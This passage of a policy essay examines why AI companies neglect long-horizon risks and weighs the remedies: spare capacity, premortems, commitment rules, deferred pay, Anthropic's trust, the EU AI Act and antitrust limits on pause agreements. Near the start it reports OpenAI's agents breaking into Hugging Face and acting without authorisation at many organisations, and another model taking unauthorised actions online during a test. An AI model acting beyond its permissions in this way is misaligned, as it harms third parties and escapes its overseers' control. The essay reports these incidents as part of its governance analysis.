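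The rivals he had in mind release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't monitor copies on other people's computers, so these rivals would find a law requiring constant monitoring much harder to obey than OpenAI would. Large companies can also spread the fixed cost of safety paperwork over far more revenue. A rule costing $50 million a year would take 0.5% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in sales, but half at one with $100 million.

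Other sceptics doubted that OpenAI had paused for safety. Liu quoted internet users who called the pause marketing, or wondered whether "safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Astra's successful launch makes a bad training run less likely for that model, but the run that OpenAI held back longest was for later versions, and OpenAI hasn't published enough for outsiders to rule one out there.

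The best reply is that outside organisations have documented the danger. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test (Axios). The companies did not invent these incidents for publicity, though they may exaggerate what the incidents imply about the future.

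OpenAI also admitted that a team had noticed warning signs weeks before the intrusion, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents (BNN Bloomberg). A company that only wanted to seem responsible would probably have preferred a less embarrassing account, although OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet once Hugging Face had gone public.

The pause is only modest evidence of sincerity, because a self-interested company might well have done the same. Suppose an observer initially thinks OpenAI is equally likely to be sincerely worried or purely self-interested. If a sincere company would pause after such an incident 90% of the time and a self-interested one 60% of the time, the observer should raise the probability that OpenAI is sincere from 50% to 60%. A pause that a self-interested company would almost never choose, such as one that gave up a large lead,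 would be much stronger evidence.

Self-interest can also favour safety. Freedman thought that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. The company had already lost several senior safety staff, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems (Axios). Skilled researchers are among AI companies' scarcest resources. If enough of them refuse to work for a careless company, the need to keep them becomes a commercial pressure to take distant risks seriously.

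## Ways to protect long-horizon decisions

The right remedy depends on why a company neglects a danger. Extra time and staff might help a company that overlooks the danger but do nothing for one that sees it and would lose its market by acting on it. Most of the remedies below have some evidence behind them, but nearly all of it comes from outside the AI industry.

### Spare capacity

Mullainathan and Shafir's main remedy for scarcity is slack, capacity that nobody has planned to use. Their best example is St John's, a Missouri hospital whose 32 operating rooms were fully booked in 2002. Emergencies made up about a fifth of the work, and each one delayed a scheduled operation. Staff worked unplanned overtime and sometimes operated at 2 a.m. On an adviser's suggestion, the hospital kept one room free for emergencies. It then performed 5.1% more operations, and the number after 3 p.m. fell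 by 45%.

Giving up a room increased output because queues grow very quickly when a system is nearly full. In the simplest queueing model, where jobs arrive at random and one team handles them, the average wait is

wait = u/(1 − u) × average length of a job

where u is the share of time the team is busy. Suppose an AI company's safety team runs tests that take a week on average. If the team is busy 80% of the time, a new test waits four weeks. If it is busy 95% of the time, the wait is 19 weeks, which is longer than many release cycles. The less busy team does about 16% less work, but it can examine a surprising result before the launch.

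The hospital is weak evidence for the psychological theory. It is a single case with no comparison hospital, and the formula explains the improvement even if nobody had tunnelled. Nobody measured whether surgeons began to notice things they had been missing. Emergencies also arrive every day, so the hospital soon learned how much spare capacity it needed. A company preparing for a catastrophe that has never happened can't learn from experience how much it needs.

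At an AI company, slack could be a block of chips that product teams may not use, a week in each release cycle with nothing scheduled, or a few engineers without product work. Slack is hard to keep free, as NASA found with the spare days in its Node 2 schedule. In the quiz experiments, players who were short of time did best when they could not borrow more, which suggests putting the reserve under someone with no launch date to meet. NASA's investigators wanted the shuttle's independent technical authority to have a similar freedom from launch dates.

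Adding a safety checklist without adding time could make tunnelling worse. In *Staying ahead of getting behind*, Loxterkamp described a doctor who reaches a patient 45 minutes late and, while the patient talks, stares at a screen of "quality measures" to complete that day. Each measure was meant to make sure doctors remembered something important.

### Imagining the failure first

If catastrophe seems too remote to think about clearly, a company could try to make it concrete with a "premortem", an exercise that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. Team members imagine that their plan has already failed badly, each write down possible reasons, and then compare their lists. An AI company might ask its staff to imagine that it is 2031, that a model released this month has caused a disaster, and that investigators have just identified a test the company should have run.

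Supporters often claim that this kind of exercise makes people 30% better at identifying the causes of future outcomes. The figure comes from a 1989 study in which Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain imaginary events. Because the events were imaginary, the researchers could count and classify the reasons people gave but could not check whether they were right. Treating the event as certain helped, and it made little difference whether people placed it in the past or the future.

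In a later study that came closer to a real planning decision, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a plan for handling a flu epidemic in 2010. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it or listed its pros and cons. Losing confidence is useful if people begin overconfident, but it doesn't necessarily mean they have found the right flaw.

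Some evidence also suggests that vivid images of the future lead people to give it more weight. Hal Hershfield and colleagues reported in 2011 that people who had seen a digitally aged image of themselves put an average of $172 out of $1,000 into a retirement account, compared with $80 for those who had seen their present selves. The money was hypothetical and the sample was small. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a company, because most of the people who would suffer in 2045 are not the ones making decisions today.

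The replication by Calderon and colleagues undermines the usual explanation of why premortems work, because it suggests that distance does little to make people think abstractly, which leaves little for a premortem to correct. But people's answers did change when researchers directly told them to think concretely. A premortem is also a direct instruction, so it might still work. Nobody has shown that premortems change what companies do about a danger decades away.

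A premortem, in which staff imagine that a project has failed and explain why, could also bring out objections that they might otherwise keep to themselves. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, staff reported only that something felt off. If they had been asked to explain an imagined failure, they might well have written "it flattered people." The exercise takes about an hour, so it is worth trying even on fairly weak evidence that it works. The main danger is that a vivid story about one failure will draw attention away from others that are harder to picture.

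### Rules that are hard to rewrite

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, reports the classic trial of a commitment device, run at a bank in the Philippines. The researchers surveyed 1,777 current and former clients, then offered a randomly chosen 710 of them an account that locked their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. The account paid no more interest than an ordinary one, so the lock was its only attraction. Of the 710, 202 (28.4%) opened one. Women whose survey answers suggested present bias were more likely to open one.

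After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among people offered the account than in the control group. This comparison includes the 72% who declined it, so the effect on those who used it must have been larger. The low take-up fits the evidence that most people are unaware of their own present bias.

Commitments can also go wrong for the people who choose them. *When Commitment Fails* describes a later Philippine trial of an account with fixed instalments, in which clients chose their own penalty for missing payments. It reports that average bank savings rose roughly three times as much as with an account that only restricted withdrawals, but 55% of clients defaulted and paid the penalty. Similarly, a company could commit to a safety requirement that turns out to be impossible to meet, or that no longer addresses the real danger.

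An AI company can usually amend its own safety framework, whereas a bank client could not reopen the account's terms whenever saving became unpleasant. This weakens any threshold in the framework, because the effective penalty for breaking a rule is the smaller of the official penalty and the cost of changing the rule. In the earlier example of a test that costs 10 and brings a benefit of 12, managers with a β of 0.75 valued testing this month at −1 and testing next month at 0.75. An immediate penalty for delay would have to exceed 1.75 to make them test now. Suppose the company sets the penalty at 5 but can rewrite the rule at a cost of 0.5 in bad publicity. The managers will rewrite the rule and delay the test, because 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 is still better than −1.

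A one-year notice period for amendments would prevent managers from amending the rules to escape a test due this month. They could still remove a test due next year, but they would not want to, because that test is worth 0.75 × (12 − 10) = 1.5 to them today. The company could still correct a bad rule, and an outside assessor could approve faster changes in emergencies. Anthropic's policy had no such protection when, in February 2026, the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

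### Paying executives for later results

Executives may neglect the long term because their companies pay them for this year's results. In *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?*, Flammer and Bansal (2017) tested whether changing executives' pay affects company performance. They studied shareholder proposals to tie pay to long-term results, for example through shares that executives can't sell for several years.

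Companies that adopt such pay voluntarily probably differ from those that don't, so a simple comparison would mislead. Flammer and Bansal instead used a method called regression discontinuity, comparing proposals that narrowly passed with proposals that narrowly failed. A company where 51% of votes favour a proposal is likely to resemble one where 49% do, and whether such a close vote passes is largely a matter of chance.

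Narrow approval raised the share price by about 1% on the day of the vote compared with narrow rejection. Operating profits also rose, but only after two years, according to the Strategic Management Society's summary, *Does a long-term orientation create value?* The companies invested more in innovation and in their relationships with employees and others. This is some of the best evidence that changing incentives can lead a company to plan further ahead, and it also suggests that short-termism harms companies.

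But an effect on profits after two years is weak evidence about a harm twenty years away. Close votes also happen mainly at companies whose shareholders disagree about pay, and those companies may not be typical. Longer-term pay still depends on how the company does, so it does not make executives account for losses that fall on the public.

Tying executives' pay to social or environmental goals might do more about those losses. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that the share of S&P 500 companies doing this rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013, and that the practice led companies to focus more on the long term and increased their value. An AI company could make part of a bonus depend on finishing safety tests before a launch, or hold pay back for ten years and cancel it if a serious hidden fault emerges. Completion of safety tests is easy to measure, and therefore easy to achieve with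 undemanding tests. Deferred pay is harder to manipulate, but it would only work if executives valued money they might not receive for a decade.

### Who controls Anthropic

A company can also give long-term decisions to people who don't profit from short-term ones. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most ambitious attempt at this among the leading AI developers. Anthropic's stock market filing describes five classes of share with very different voting power.

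| Class | Main holders | What the holders can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes between them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
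| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of most directors |

The trust chooses a majority of the board, and the founders' share normally determines who fills the remaining seats. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. If they thought a release was reckless, they could advise or replace the directors, but could not stop the release.

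Four of the trust's five seats are filled. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as a global health executive, a national security expert, a Harvard physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, its votes split the same way as the Class A votes. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their holding company for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust's influence should grow as founders leave.

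A large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders can still change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, as the company explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* when it introduced the trust in 2023. A critic replied in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The listing has made outside investors less likely to overrule the trust, because they can't win a general vote without the founders. But founders and employees can still overrule it together, as Mowshowitz noted.

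Both groups have a lot of money at stake. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth almost $20 billion at the offering price of $83. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would still leave each of them with about $4 billion in shares. Employees have shares too, though some joined because of the company's reputation for caution and might defend the trust for that reason.

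Anthropic's trust structure is a reasonable answer to impatient investors, and a stable majority of patient directors could also prevent the reversals that arise when patient and impatient members share power. The structure has not been publicly tested by a case in which the trust's directors gave up a major product against the founders' wishes. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out once staff rebelled. Anthropic's trustees would similarly need enough staff support to stop a launch.

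### What one company can do in a race

All the remedies so far can work at a single company. The two-company example, in which each company can test fully or cut testing short, shows what happens to these remedies if companies neglect long-horizon risks because they are racing each other.

Suppose one company makes a binding promise to test. Its rival still prefers to cut testing, because cutting is worth 80 to it and testing is worth 50. The company that promised ends up with −10, when it would have had 35 by cutting too. A commitment device that would have helped a present-biased company has made this one worse off and left the chance of disaster at 10%.

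A board that cares about the whole world does only a little better. If its rival tests, the board will test too, because cutting would expose the world to an expected loss of 1,000. If its rival cuts, the world already faces that loss, and in this example a second company that cuts adds nothing to it, so the board would cut too and compete for the prize. Both companies could settle on testing, but only if both boards care about the whole world.

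| Remedy at one company | If the cause is the matching bias or incentive | If the cause is a race |
|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Staff have time to notice neglected risks | Managers see the risk and spend the reserve on competing |
| Imagining failure | Distant dangers become easier to picture | Helps only if managers had underestimated the danger |
| A binding commitment | Managers stop putting off precautions | The company keeps its word and loses the market |
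| Long-term pay | Executives give more weight to later losses | Patient executives still gain by cutting |
| A public-interest board | Directors resist impatient investors | Works if rivals have similar boards, or if one company's restraint lowers the danger |

The exception for premortems could be important. In the example, if each company expects the other to test, neither gains by skipping tests once the chance of disaster is above 25%. A premortem that convinced managers the chance was 30% rather than 10% could therefore change what both companies do. Researchers who reveal a danger and share the evidence with rivals might slow a race in the same way, even though no company has to act on their findings.

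Companies have some room to resist commercial pressure. Customers may pay for reliability, and in November Anthropic took two steps on its own. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training, and *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reported that it had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it may use a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the news, so investors did not immediately punish the company, although share prices move for many reasons.

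Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long as Anthropic was prepared to wait on its own. We would expect such a gap in a race between developers. A company whose only problem was present bias would have more reason to bind itself to the full period at once.

### Binding every rival

If a rule requires all competitors to take the same precaution, none of them loses the market by taking it. Of the laws now in force, the European Union's AI Act comes closest to such a rule. It applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, protect them against theft, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and report serious incidents.

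These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. If that fails, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

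The power to withdraw a model is likely to matter more than the fine. In the two-company example, suppose that the market of 100 is one year's turnover and that a regulator always catches a company that cuts testing. If one company cuts testing while its rival doesn't, a 3% fine takes 3 and leaves it with about 77, compared with the 50 it would earn by testing. If the regulator instead bars it from a third of the market, it earns 0.9 × 66.7 − 10 = 50, the same as by testing. Barring it from more than a third would make testing the better choice, even when the rival cuts testing, because a company that tests would then have the part of the market closed to its rival to itself.

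Europe could make up well under a third of a particular developer's market, and no regulator catches every violator. The Act also lets companies develop AI as fast as they like if they manage the risks, so it is better suited to ensuring that all rivals run a test than to making them all wait.

In November, Amodei proposed five elements of a possible American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. He would let states pass stricter rules and would not let companies escape liability by pointing to their compliance, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agreed on both points and thought liability was vital but not enough on its own.

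Outside evaluators matter because each company needs to know that its rivals are keeping to the rule. In September, Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, and Anthropic committed to accepting them before any law required it. That month's White House accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

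### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Companies could also agree to slow down. Anthropic has said it expects it would pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. But American competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to supply less. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms, but condemn a few kinds whatever the justification, including agreements to restrict output.

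Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other companies stop developing similar models. They resume once somebody has dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to the scheme.

| Version of the scheme | Legal risk | Likely effect on a race |
|---|---|---|
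| Each company decides for itself whether to pause | Low, since there is no agreement | Weak, because rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate | Stronger, but one company's failed test still restricts others |
| The companies sign a formal agreement with each other | High | Strongest, if they can check compliance |

Verification and penalties would make the agreement credible, but they would also help a court establish that it existed. The companies might not be able to defend it on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat catastrophic AI risk differently, but companies that lost could have to pay three times the damage they had caused. Felstead thinks that prospect alone could deter companies from agreeing.

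In September, plaintiffs sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally coordinated to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The accusation doesn't show that there was an agreement, but it gives company lawyers another reason to advise against one.

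AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow down together. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that want both more regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). But a company in a race could sincerely want both, since either would stop rivals from overtaking it while it was being careful.

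Felstead thinks a law would be the cleanest solution. If a statute required every developer to stop at a specified threshold, companies that stopped would be obeying the law rather than conspiring. He considers such a law unlikely soon, so he also suggests that regulators explain which safety agreements they would accept. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows that specialists are still debating whether existing law can distinguish narrow safety cooperation from collusion.

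### Cost, entrenchment and rivals outside the rules

Slowing down can hurt the public as well as the companies. Amodei supports it, but he also believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, many people could die because of a year's delay. He argues that an extra year or two of research on today's models would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, whereas a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too simple to learn from. The value of a delay therefore depends heavily on when it comes and how companies use it.

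The second objection is that common rules could protect the companies already in front. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. An agreement to pause would preserve the current ranking, and executives who meet to discuss safety could easily go on to discuss prices. A narrower arrangement would reduce this danger. Companies could share test results with an independent auditor, avoid discussing prices or customers, and let a public body decide when a pause begins and ends. Felstead likewise opposes a general exemption and wants conditions strict enough to keep a safety agreement from becoming cover for collusion.

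The hardest problem is a capable rival that the rules don't reach. The AI Act has little effect on a developer that doesn't sell in Europe, and an American statute wouldn't bind a company in China. If two careful companies obey a rule and a third ignores it, the third can still take the market and cause the disaster the rule was meant to prevent. Amodei therefore also proposes talks with China and continued export controls on advanced chips, which would make it harder for outsiders to catch up.

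A group of companies that slows down together is much like the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose safety depends on the size of its lead. If the strongest outsider is nine months behind, the group can spend six months on precautions and stay ahead. It could delay for two years without losing its lead only if the outsider joined, fell further behind or had its own reasons to wait.
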